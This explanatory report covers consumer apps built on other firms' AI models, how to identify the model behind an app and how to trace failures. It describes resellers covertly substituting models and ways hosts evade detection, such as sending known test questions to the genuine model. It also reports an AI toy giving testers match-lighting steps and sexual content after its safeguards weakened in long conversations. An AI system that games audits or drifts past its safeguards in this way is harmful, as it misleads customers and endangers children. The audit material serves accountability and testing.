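# How consumer AI apps hide the rare, costly failures of the models they run on

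## What a wrapper is and what it can hide

A wrapper is a consumer app or device whose main function comes from another company's model. The model developer is the company that trained the model, and the app maker is the company that sells the wrapper under its own name. A hotel chain's trip planner, a budgeting app that answers questions in plain English and a phone's voice assistant can all be wrappers. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Gemini, Google's family of models, would power a redesigned Siri. *Appification in the Age of AI* (van der Vlist and Weltevrede, 2026) cites that deal as part of a wider change in which AI is becoming an invisible foundation for everyday apps that users may not recognise or choose.

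The less a wrapper adds to the model it runs on, the closer it is to white-labelling, which means selling one firm's product under another firm's name. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives two early examples that are close to white-labelling: exam-proctoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities, and copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3.

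Many wrappers only answer questions. Others are agents, AI systems that take actions such as placing an order or making a payment. What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which are what the user has allowed the app to see or do, such as read a balance or charge a card. Permission to move or spend money creates tail risk, the risk of outcomes that are rare in any one use but very costly. For example, an app can move money correctly for months and then empty a current account the day before the mortgage payment is due, and few users will have seen such a failure before it happens to them.

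### One request, from the phone to the bank and back

Suppose a user types "move my spare cash to savings" into a money app. The app puts those words into a longer message that also contains the app maker's standing instructions (what to refuse, how much to leave in the current account), some recent balances, and a list of actions the software can carry out.

The message then goes to a cloud host or a routing service, which sends different requests to different models behind one interface. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a setup in which a cheap model quickly sorts the request or checks it against content policies, and a more advanced model writes the answer. A single message may therefore pass through models from two developers.

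The model cannot access the account directly. It takes in text and outputs text, and for this request the useful output is a structured command such as "transfer 400 from current to savings". The app maker's code then either runs the command or first shows the user a confirmation screen. Most of the danger is in the amount, because the user never said what "spare" means. If the app maker has set no rule, the model infers an amount from the balances and bills the app included in the message, which may leave out a rent payment due tomorrow.

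The connector comes next. This is a company, such as Plaid, that links apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT's personal finance feature uses a connector. It supports more than 12,000 institutions and shows users their spending, investments and upcoming payments, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week in October 2026 that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read balances. Some customers bypass the connector by giving an agent their username and password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, drawing on reporting by Axios, says that banks have found these unvetted agents in accounts, often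 in breach of the bank's terms of service.

Starling, a British bank, launched its own assistant in March 2026 that sets up automatic transfers into savings pots when a customer asks. The assistant runs on Gemini, but the bank controls both the app and the account, so the transfer needs no outside connector.

The bank then returns a confirmation or an error, the app passes it to the model, and the model writes a sentence such as "Done, I've moved £400". Like any model output, that sentence can be wrong, so the record of what happened is the bank's statement.

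| Link | Who sets the rules | Who holds the data | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | App maker, through its instructions and terms | App maker: the request, the chat history, linked balances | The text box, the reply, perhaps a confirmation screen |
| Routing service or cloud host | App maker picks the models; the host sets its own terms | The host, as far as its contract allows | Usually nothing |
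| Model | Model developer, through training and usage policy | Whoever runs the model: its developer, a host or the app maker | The wording of the reply |
| Connector | Connector and bank, within the user's consent | Connector: account details and transactions | A consent screen |
| Bank | Bank, under its terms and the law | Bank: the official record | The statement |

Apps differ in who runs the model. Pinterest uses Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pinterest's chief executive says the company runs its AI tools on its own secure cloud infrastructure. An app maker that rents a model over the internet sends each request to someone else's machines.

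No one in the chain sees all of it. A company knows the firms it deals with directly, perhaps the firms one step beyond them, and little after that, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The path through the chain can also change from one use to the next. Smaller app makers typically sign the model developer's standard contract and pay per request, while the developer keeps the right to change or withdraw the service. An app that a reviewer tested in spring may therefore behave differently in autumn, even if the app maker has changed nothing. Outsiders cannot see the whole chain either. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, and they warn that private deals are missing. Their map can show that two firms do business, but not which model answered a particular customer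 on a particular day.

### Model, permissions and failures

A wrapper can hide which model runs, what the app may do, and how it fails. An app maker can disclose one of these without disclosing the others. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) names the model and the cloud host, promises that customers' data will not be used for training, and says the assistant is opt-in. It does not report how often the assistant misreads an instruction. A company could instead publish its error rate for transfers without naming the model, which would probably tell a saver more.

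The model's name matters mainly because every app built on a model may inherit its weaknesses, and the app maker may notice only when something odd happens. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them depended on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. So an assessor who knows the model's name can often find its system card, the developer's published report on how it tested the model and how the model fails.

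An app's permissions are easy to overlook because the screen looks the same whatever the app is allowed to do. The same chat box can answer a question or act on a website, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not expect a given request to trigger a real action. Products that look alike also differ in when they ask for approval. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval before a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser continued on its own after the user's first instruction.

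Failures are the area with the least public information. Companies published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model fills only part of this gap at best, since dangerous behaviour can also come from the tools, memory and rules that the app maker adds. These counts cover only what companies publish, and a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The Index also left out single-purpose products, so a savings app would not have qualified regardless of how much money it moved, and there is no comparable count here for small money apps.

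### Why the information is missing

App makers sometimes withhold what they know. Most branded chatbots, for example, won't tell users which model they run on. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. Companies usually defend it as a way to protect trade secrets or stop people gaming the system. Either defence may be sincere, but it may also hide a design choice that benefits the company and harms the public. The remedy is a duty to disclose, which they would tailor to the audience because customers, competitors and the public need different information. A savings app, for instance, might have to give users its error rates and give a regulator its full technical set-up. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a company can reveal its error patterns without giving away trade secrets. If they are right, companies lose most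 of their excuse for not disclosing failures. Their argument is a legal one, however, and they have not tested whether such duties change what companies do.

Even when a model is fully open, customers may not know that an app runs on it. Laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems are therefore a poor fit for wrappers. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests such laws in its summary of a typology by the sociologist Jenna Burrell.

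In other cases nobody set out to hide anything from the user, but no contract requires anyone to pass the information on. The model developer keeps its test results to itself, and the app maker does the same with the complaints it receives. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how knowledge of risks is split among firms along the chain, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality, while the user at the end is expected to manage those risks. Ordering the app maker to disclose what it knows achieves little if nobody has told it about the risks. Contract terms or laws help if they require firms to give notice of model changes, pass test results down the chain, and pass incident reports up it. European data protection law has a partial version of this requirement. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people have a right to know who receives their personal data.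 But Cobbe and colleagues note that a company that does not know the recipients' identities can give categories instead, and a category such as "cloud providers" is not much use.

Sometimes no one knows about a risk because it arises from the way several firms' technologies combine and appears only once people use the product. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the term "complexity opacity" for a related difficulty, in which each part makes sense but the whole is too much for a reviewer to work through. No disclosure rule can make firms report a risk that no one knows about, so someone has to test the assembled app and keep logs of what each component did.

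Companies have an incentive to present a simple fact as complicated. Capelouto quotes Amit Jain, head of Luma AI, calling this kind of transparency "impossible to implement", and explains that several models may share one conversation. But the app maker chose those models and pays for them, so it should be able to publish a list, even if labelling every message might well be awkward.

### The case for wrappers

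Few companies could offer an AI product if each had to train its own model, which takes large amounts of data, scarce expertise and a great deal of computing power. An app maker can instead rent a finished model, pay per request, and compare models on price. Pinterest's chief executive told investors that open-source models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would. That is the company's own figure, and Pinterest need not pass the saving on, but cheaper models make free or low-priced apps easier to sustain.

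App makers also add specialist knowledge and safeguards. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data, rely on OpenAI for computing power, and sell the result as an assistant for attorneys. Apps with a narrow task also have fewer ways to go wrong. Hilton's trip planner, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, often declined or cut short Capelouto's political questions. Some makers restrict what their agents can access. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only 8 documented limits on their tools' permissions and only 7 documented defences against prompt injection, an attack in which hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent. But a bare model connected to a bank account would have neither protection.

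The simpler interface is worth money to some people. A Starling customer can say that she needs £500 for a trip to Paris in July, and the assistant works out the monthly amount and sets up the transfers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that customers of three big US banks (Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America) keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay them no interest, largely because they rarely look for better rates. An agent that reliably moved idle cash would help those customers. It would also cost the banks cheap funding, so their ban on outside agents may not be purely about safety. JPMorgan is also building its own service for moving idle cash.

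Defenders of wrappers also argue that which model an app uses hardly matters once its maker has tuned it for a small job, such as searching a product list or processing a refund. That seems right for picking a shade of lipstick. The argument is much less convincing for a request like "move my spare cash", because the model has to work out how much the user can spare, and the user bears the cost of a bad guess.

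### What an assessor has to ask

The person who must judge such an app may be a consumer adviser, a journalist, a regulator or a customer's careful relative. The order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. For instance, nobody can estimate a loss without knowing how much money the app can access.

1. Which model, or which set of models, does the app run on?
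2. When something goes wrong, does the fault lie in the model or in what the app maker built around it?
3. What can the app see and do with the user's money and accounts, and when does it ask first?
4. How often do rare, costly failures happen, and how large can one be?
5. Who pays for a wrong payment?
6. Who answers for the product when one firm's name is on it and another firm made the part that failed?
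7. Which users can bear the loss, and which should stay away?
8. How can the app maker tell users about that loss so that they understand it before they grant permission?

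## Identify the model behind the app

The strongest evidence of which model an app runs on comes from company contracts and technical documents. The app's network traffic is the next strongest, and sometimes contains the model's identifier. Statistical fingerprinting compares the app's answers with those of known models and gives a probability that they come from the same model. Asking the chatbot is the weakest method, but it is the only one most users can try.

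A contract shows which model a company agreed to use, network traffic shows which model the app requested, and a fingerprint is evidence of which model answered. These models can differ because of model substitution, in which a provider serves a request with a different model from the one it named to the customer.

### Contracts and documents

Some of the best documentary evidence comes from the US Congress. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their joint report, published that November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), describes document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers the assistant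 for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese model developer or had paid one. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. An assessor who looks for the model developer among the app maker's suppliers may therefore find no contract or invoice. Internal documents, such as deployment lists and evaluation records, are more useful in such cases. The House report warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The two committee chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so their account of the dangers calls for some caution, but the facts about Airbnb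 and DoorDash come from the companies themselves.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that one of the report's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials. In ordinary software, a bill of materials lists the components inside a product. An AI bill of materials that gave each model's name, version and installation date would answer most of the questions in this section.

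A consumer adviser can't demand internal records, but some documents are public. A privacy policy may name the companies that process customers' data, and an app maker may publish a technical report or announce a partnership. Its press office will sometimes answer a direct question. These sources go out of date when the app maker changes models, so the adviser should record the date of the source along with the name of the model.

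### Network traffic and the Cursor case

When software calls a model on someone else's servers, the request normally has to specify the model. If that request passes through the user's device in readable form, the user can inspect it, usually with a debug proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet and records the traffic.

Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its Cursor tool, on 19 March 2026. The launch post gave test scores and prices but did not mention any outside model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer who goes by Fynn ran Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy and found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training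 by trial and reward.

Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so the evidence was available only because of an oversight. Companies also choose their own identifiers, and Fynn joked that Cursor could at least have renamed this one. In many consumer apps, the phone contacts only the app maker's server, which then calls the model, so a proxy on the phone would reveal nothing about the model. But when an identifier does turn up, it can be very specific. This one included the base model's version and hinted at how Cursor had trained it, and Cursor had no obvious reason to plant a false one.

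Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed that the model was built on Kimi, but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dated the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains how the company chose it.

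Under Moonshot's licence, users should in principle have been able to learn all this without a proxy. The company releases Kimi under a modified version of the MIT licence, which in its standard form lets anyone use the software commercially. In a later post, Willison (2026) traces the modification to Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Under the modified licence, a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name on its user interface. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. But the agreement with Fireworks may have set other terms, and Moonshot did not complain, though it had the most obvious grounds to. The clause would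 in any case do little for users of small apps, since a budgeting app that earns $1 million a month could run on Kimi K2 without having to display the model's name.

Cursor's later history shows how quickly an identification can become outdated. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, but that the company was by then training new models from scratch. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere had told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

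### How fingerprinting works

Two models rarely word their answers in the same way, even when both answers are correct. Fingerprinting uses these differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a tool called LLMmap, which works roughly like this:

1. The auditor picks a fixed set of questions that bring out differences between models.
2. The auditor puts them to every model on a list of candidates, using access known to be genuine, and software turns each model's answers into a long list of numbers. That list works like a set of map coordinates, with many more than two dimensions.
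3. The auditor puts the same questions to the unknown service and converts its answers in the same way.
4. The software measures the distance from the unknown service to each candidate. The nearest candidate is the match.
5. The auditor checks whether the match is close enough, by comparing its distance with the one that the official model gets in the same test.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line one. If the coordinates of the two points are x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, then

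D = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so even the official model is some distance from its own reference point. For OpenAI's official GPT-5-mini, the average distance was 14.57. For a reseller's version, it was 18.63, or 1.28 times as far. The auditors treated anything beyond 1.25 times the official distance as suspicious, even if the nearest candidate was the right model.

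A match is evidence of which model an app uses, but it isn't proof. The software can only choose from its list, so if the real model isn't on it, some other model will still be the closest match. A model that imitates the named one well enough could also match.

The method also makes ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services they had built, three honest and three that secretly used another model. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. Those are good results, but how reliable a result is for a particular app depends on how common substitution is. If 50 apps out of 1,000 secretly used a different model, the test would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 28 of the 950 honest apps, so more than a third of the apps it flagged would be honest. A pass would be much more reliable, since only two or three of the roughly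 920 apps that passed would be substituting. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers knew in advance which substitutes they were looking for.

A second method, Model Equality Testing, does without the list of candidates. It checks only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the calculation, which in slightly simplified notation is

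MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the official model, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, or fragment of a word. If one model wrote everything, an official answer resembles a service answer about as much as it resembles another official answer, so the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles, redoes the calculation, and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, this test missed almost 19% of substitutions, many more than LLMmap did.

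Cai and colleagues also examined how a dishonest host could escape detection. One way is to serve a quantised model, a compressed copy of the right model that stores its numbers less precisely. The text classifiers they trained to tell originals from compressed copies did no better than chance. Equality testing could detect compression in two large Llama models, but not if the host used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

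All these methods suit someone who can send raw questions to a model and control its settings, which an ordinary user of a travel or budgeting app can't do. The app adds its own instructions to every message and may refuse anything off topic, and its maker may have trained the model further. Each of these makes the app's answers differ more from the reference answers, so a poor match is weak evidence that someone has substituted a different model.

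### The CISPA audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, used these tools on what they call shadow APIs. An API is the interface through which one piece of software sends requests to another. A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer does not offer them, and does not document where its own access comes from. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three of the services in depth, labelled A, E and H. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address for one model at one service).

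Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, failed the fingerprint test because their answers were closest to some other model. Three more matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance. The eleven failures were a mixed group:

| Sold as | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
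| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A and E |

Only six of the eleven clearly point to a weaker or cheaper model, and four point to a larger or newer one. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to replace GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so the fingerprint may be confusing closely related models in such cases. The Gemini matches are more believable because the controlled trial included that pair and the tool distinguished the two models well. Customers may still have overpaid, since service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

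The match between the GPT-5 endpoints and GLM-4-9B is doubtful, although it looks like the worst fraud in the table. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 by services A and E scored only 2 to 8 points below the official model. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is much smaller than expected from such a swap. Equality testing also found that the answers differed from GPT-5's, so something was probably wrong at both endpoints, but GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have written all of the answers.

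The largest drop in accuracy came from endpoints whose fingerprints matched the right model. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the US medical licensing exam questions in MedQA. Through each of the three resellers, it answered about 37% correctly, and its score on a legal test fell by more than 40 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. That would explain the medical and legal scores, but it is hard to reconcile with the results on AIME 2025, where reasoning should matter most and equality testing found no difference between these endpoints and Google's own. The three resellers also had almost identical scores, so a shared supplier or setting seems more likely than three separate schemes.

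Whatever the cause, an app could truthfully name its model and still perform far worse than that model's published results. An assessor who has confirmed the name still needs to test the app on the task it is used for. Price can't replace this test. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no link between a higher price and a smaller loss of accuracy, although with so few endpoints they could easily have missed a moderate one.

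The audit is only indirect evidence about consumer apps. Shadow APIs sell to developers and researchers, and private individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17. The researchers excluded official cloud channels and routing services that disclose their suppliers, such as OpenRouter. They picked the three services partly for popularity and do not extend their findings on model identity to the other 14. A hotel chain that buys from Anthropic or Google under contract is in a very different position. The results would matter to consumers if a small app maker bought cheap access from such a reseller, because the app maker might not know which model it was selling either.

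### Asking the chatbot

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot. Capelouto tried this for the news site Semafor in August 2026, in dozens of conversations with branded chatbots. Virtually all of them refused to name their model, however he put the question. Kayak's travel assistant credited the company's own staff "with a little help from some AI wizards". A Kayak spokesperson later said that the assistant runs on OpenAI's technology.

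Capelouto also looked for indirect clues. Some Chinese models avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, so he asked the chatbots political questions. Kayak's gave a measured answer about Taiwan. Hilton's planner was most evasive on topics to do with China, which could have suggested a Chinese model, but a spokesperson confirmed that it runs on Claude Sonnet. An ordinary content filter probably explains the evasiveness. The trial was informal, with no published list of chatbots or questions, so it gives no refusal rate for the industry. It does suggest that asking the press office is a better way to identify the model than questioning the chatbot.

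Even if a chatbot did name its model, its answer would be weak evidence. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a one-line instruction saying they were Llama, from Meta. The models mostly repeated this, though they occasionally named their real developer. Without such an instruction, the models they tested usually gave the right family and developer, but when asked for technical details such as their size, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Size matters to an assessor because a small model and a large one from the same family can fail at different rates.

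### Does the base model matter after fine-tuning?

Some app makers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and the result can perform much better than the original model's scores suggest. Cursor made Composer 2 by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, with far more extra training than most app makers could afford, and published scores from before and after. On CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

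The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's run and 73.0 in Moonshot's. Cursor describes the two models as similar on that test. So the extra training helped most on tasks like the ones Cursor had trained for, and may have changed the model much less elsewhere. All three benchmarks measure how often a coding task succeeds. They don't show whether Composer 2 kept Kimi's rare and costly mistakes, which is what someone judging a money app would most want to know.

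Robinson's "quarter of the compute" measures how much computing each stage took, so it doesn't show how much of the final behaviour came from each. Cursor clearly thought the base model mattered, since it compared candidates on coding knowledge and other skills before choosing Kimi.

Fine-tuning can remove an inherited fault. Capelouto mentions studies in which researchers undid the censorship in Chinese models by adjusting their weights. But somebody has to know about the fault and decide to fix it, and for that they need to know which model they started with. Replacing the base model can also be slow. DoorDash told the House investigators that it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. If someone found a serious weakness in such a model, customers could be exposed to it for much of that time.

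Most wrappers involve far less training than Composer 2. An app maker that rents a general model and adds a page of instructions leaves the model unchanged, so the published tests of that model are a reasonable place to start. The more an app maker has trained its model, the less you can learn from those tests and the more it needs to publish its own.

### Does routing make disclosure impractical?

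If an app sends different requests to different models, a single model name on the screen can't be accurate for all of them. The mix may change from week to week as prices change, and the app may switch to a backup when its usual model is busy. On this point, the industry has a serious argument for its claim that telling users which model they are talking to is impossible.

But the app maker's software has to specify a model in each request, as the identifier in Cursor's traffic shows, and it can store that name with the date and time. Large companies evidently keep some such records already. When Congress asked, Airbnb could say which model it used for each job, and DoorDash could say how many Chinese model families it used and what they cost. Even OpenRouter, whose whole business is routing requests, can disclose where they go.

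An app might use several models in turn to handle the request "move my spare cash to savings". If £400 leaves the user's account on the wrong day, she needs to be able to find out which model set the amount. A published list of models would help more if it included each model's job and start date. The app maker should also keep a record for every transaction in case of a dispute.

The app maker's records show which model it requested, but the host may have served another. Cai and colleagues point out that a host might do this for innocent reasons, such as spreading the load at busy times. The app maker can check much more easily than its customers can, because it can send test questions without the app's own instructions affecting the answers. It can also write a ban on substitution into the contract. Some hosts return log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each word it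 produced and give stronger evidence than the text alone. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidates at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can prove which software ran inside them. An app maker could use them to get proof of which model answered. But the host has to install the hardware and agree to use it, and a host that is secretly saving money by running a cheaper model has little reason to do so unless its customers insist.

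## Separate the app's own failures from the model's

Once an assessor knows which model an app uses, the next step is to find out whether a failure came from the model or from what the app maker built around it. If the model is at fault, other apps built on it may fail in the same way, so switching to one of them may not help the customer. A better model may not fix a failure caused by the app maker's own work. Finding the cause doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a product that the app maker sells under its own name.

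AI toys provide some of the best public evidence, because a consumer group has tested several and published the toys' responses. The toys can't spend anyone's money, but their makers add much the same layers to a model as the maker of a budgeting app does.

### What the app maker adds

The app maker's main tool is its standing instructions to the model. A toy maker might instruct the model to talk like a friendly bear, avoid certain subjects and send the child to a parent for difficult questions. A model usually follows such instructions, but they are only text, and nothing forces it to.

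A content filter, which may be a list of banned words or a second model, separately checks what the user says or what the model writes. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published by the US consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, that the robot Miko 3 lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. They also found a Google case study that seems to imply Gemini helps filter conversations on Miko's products. If so, an assessor has two models to identify. Filters and instructions also let a good deal through. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested Miko 3 and two other toys, all with safeguards, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children.

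An app can check a user's age by asking for a birth date, letting a parent set the age, or having the model guess it from the conversation. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited the last method in five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers asked each chatbot to estimate the user's age, then recorded the estimate and any action the chatbot took. An assessor should also record both, because a correct guess doesn't protect the user unless the app acts on it.

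An app's memory, meaning what it carries over from earlier messages, makes it more useful but can also weaken its safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 mostly avoided this problem because it carried over so little. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, it couldn't answer. This made it a duller companion, but also harder to lead step by step into an unsuitable subject.

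Storage and logging determine what can leak and what anyone can check afterwards, though they don't directly affect the answers. Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's model), gives parents full transcripts and says it deletes them after 90 days. Miko gives parents a usage summary, which showed 19 minutes for a week in which the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. FoloToy, which makes a teddy bear called Kumma, gave parents no record.

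Other parts of a product can cause failures that look like the model's. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and began chatting about the game with a user whose age was set to five. The fault was in the speech recognition, since the model gave a sensible answer to the words it received.

### How to attribute a failure

The basic method is to run the same prompts on the bare model and in the app, then change one layer at a time.

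1. Decide what counts as a failure in this product. "In a kitchen drawer" is a good answer to an adult who asks where the knives are, and a bad one for a toy to give a four-year-old.
2. Put each prompt to the bare model, through the developer's API and with no added instructions. The public version of ChatGPT won't do, because it is itself an app with its own instructions and filters.
3. Put the same prompts to the app. Repeat every prompt many times in both places, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
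4. Compare the failure rates, using the table below.
5. Add the app's layers to the bare model one by one, and note when the rate changes.

| Bare model | App | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The app has inherited a weakness and its safeguards miss it |
| Fails | Passes | The safeguards work, at least on these prompts |
| Passes | Fails | Something the app maker added or left out causes the failure |
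| Passes | Passes | The test has found no failure |

When the money app moves £400 to savings the day before the rent is due, the tester gives the bare model the same balances and a full list of bills, including the rent. If the model now leaves enough in the account, the tester checks what the app sent it. If the app left out the rent, the app maker is at fault. If the app included the rent and the model still moves the £400 when the tester reruns the exact message, the model misjudged the amount. The app maker would still share the blame if it had no rule to stop a transfer that left too little for the next bill.

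Long conversations need their own comparison. Suppose a toy gives unsafe answers 3% of the time in a new conversation and 15% of the time after half an hour, while the bare model gives them 20% of the time in a new conversation. The safeguards clearly help at first, but these figures don't show why the toy gets worse. To find out, the tester runs the bare model through the same half-hour conversation. If its rate stays near 20%, the app's safeguards are becoming less effective. If its rate rises to 60%, the model itself is getting worse, and the safeguards are catching nearly as large a share of unsafe answers as before.

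Changing one layer at a time can mislead when two safeguards do the same job. If the instructions and the filter would each block a question about matches, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks useless. The tester should therefore also try each safeguard alone, and then remove both.

Only the app maker can run the whole procedure, because outsiders usually can't read the instructions or switch off the filter. But outsiders can start a new conversation, change the age setting, or type a question instead of speaking it. A few apps, as Kumma did, also let the user choose the model.

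### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, sold by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. When PIRG tested it in 2025, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could pick other models on a website. PIRG bought four toys, one of which couldn't stay online long enough to test. Researchers tested the other three without involving children. They asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of a conversation and later in sessions that lasted ten minutes to an hour.

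On the default GPT-4o setting, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised asking an adult. In longer conversations, also on GPT-4o, it discussed sexual practices in detail and raised some that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The researchers had introduced the subject and, in some conversations, pursued it persistently. They acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask in the same way.

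Kumma gave the step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Later coverage didn't always distinguish between the two settings. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists the fire-lighting advice among the bear's failures but names only OpenAI as the supplier of its model.

These results don't show which model was safer, because Murray and colleagues don't describe asking Kumma the same questions on both settings or running either model without the toy. GPT-4o might have explained how to light a match too, and Mistral Large might have been just as explicit about sex. They also describe the published answers as a sample, since the toys' replies varied between attempts.

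The answers give some clues about the cause. On the Mistral setting, Kumma called the user "little buddy" and warned that matches are for grown-ups, so FoloToy had probably told the model that it was talking to a child. The model gave the steps for lighting matches anyway, and no filter stopped them. The sexual conversations fit the weakness that OpenAI had already described, in which safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on. An app maker could have known this and guarded against it, for instance by ending long conversations or checking every reply with a separate filter.

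Curio's rocket kept to its limits much better, even in long sessions. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may well have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, better safeguards from Curio would explain much of the difference. But the policy also lists Perplexity, and Curio doesn't say which model writes the replies.

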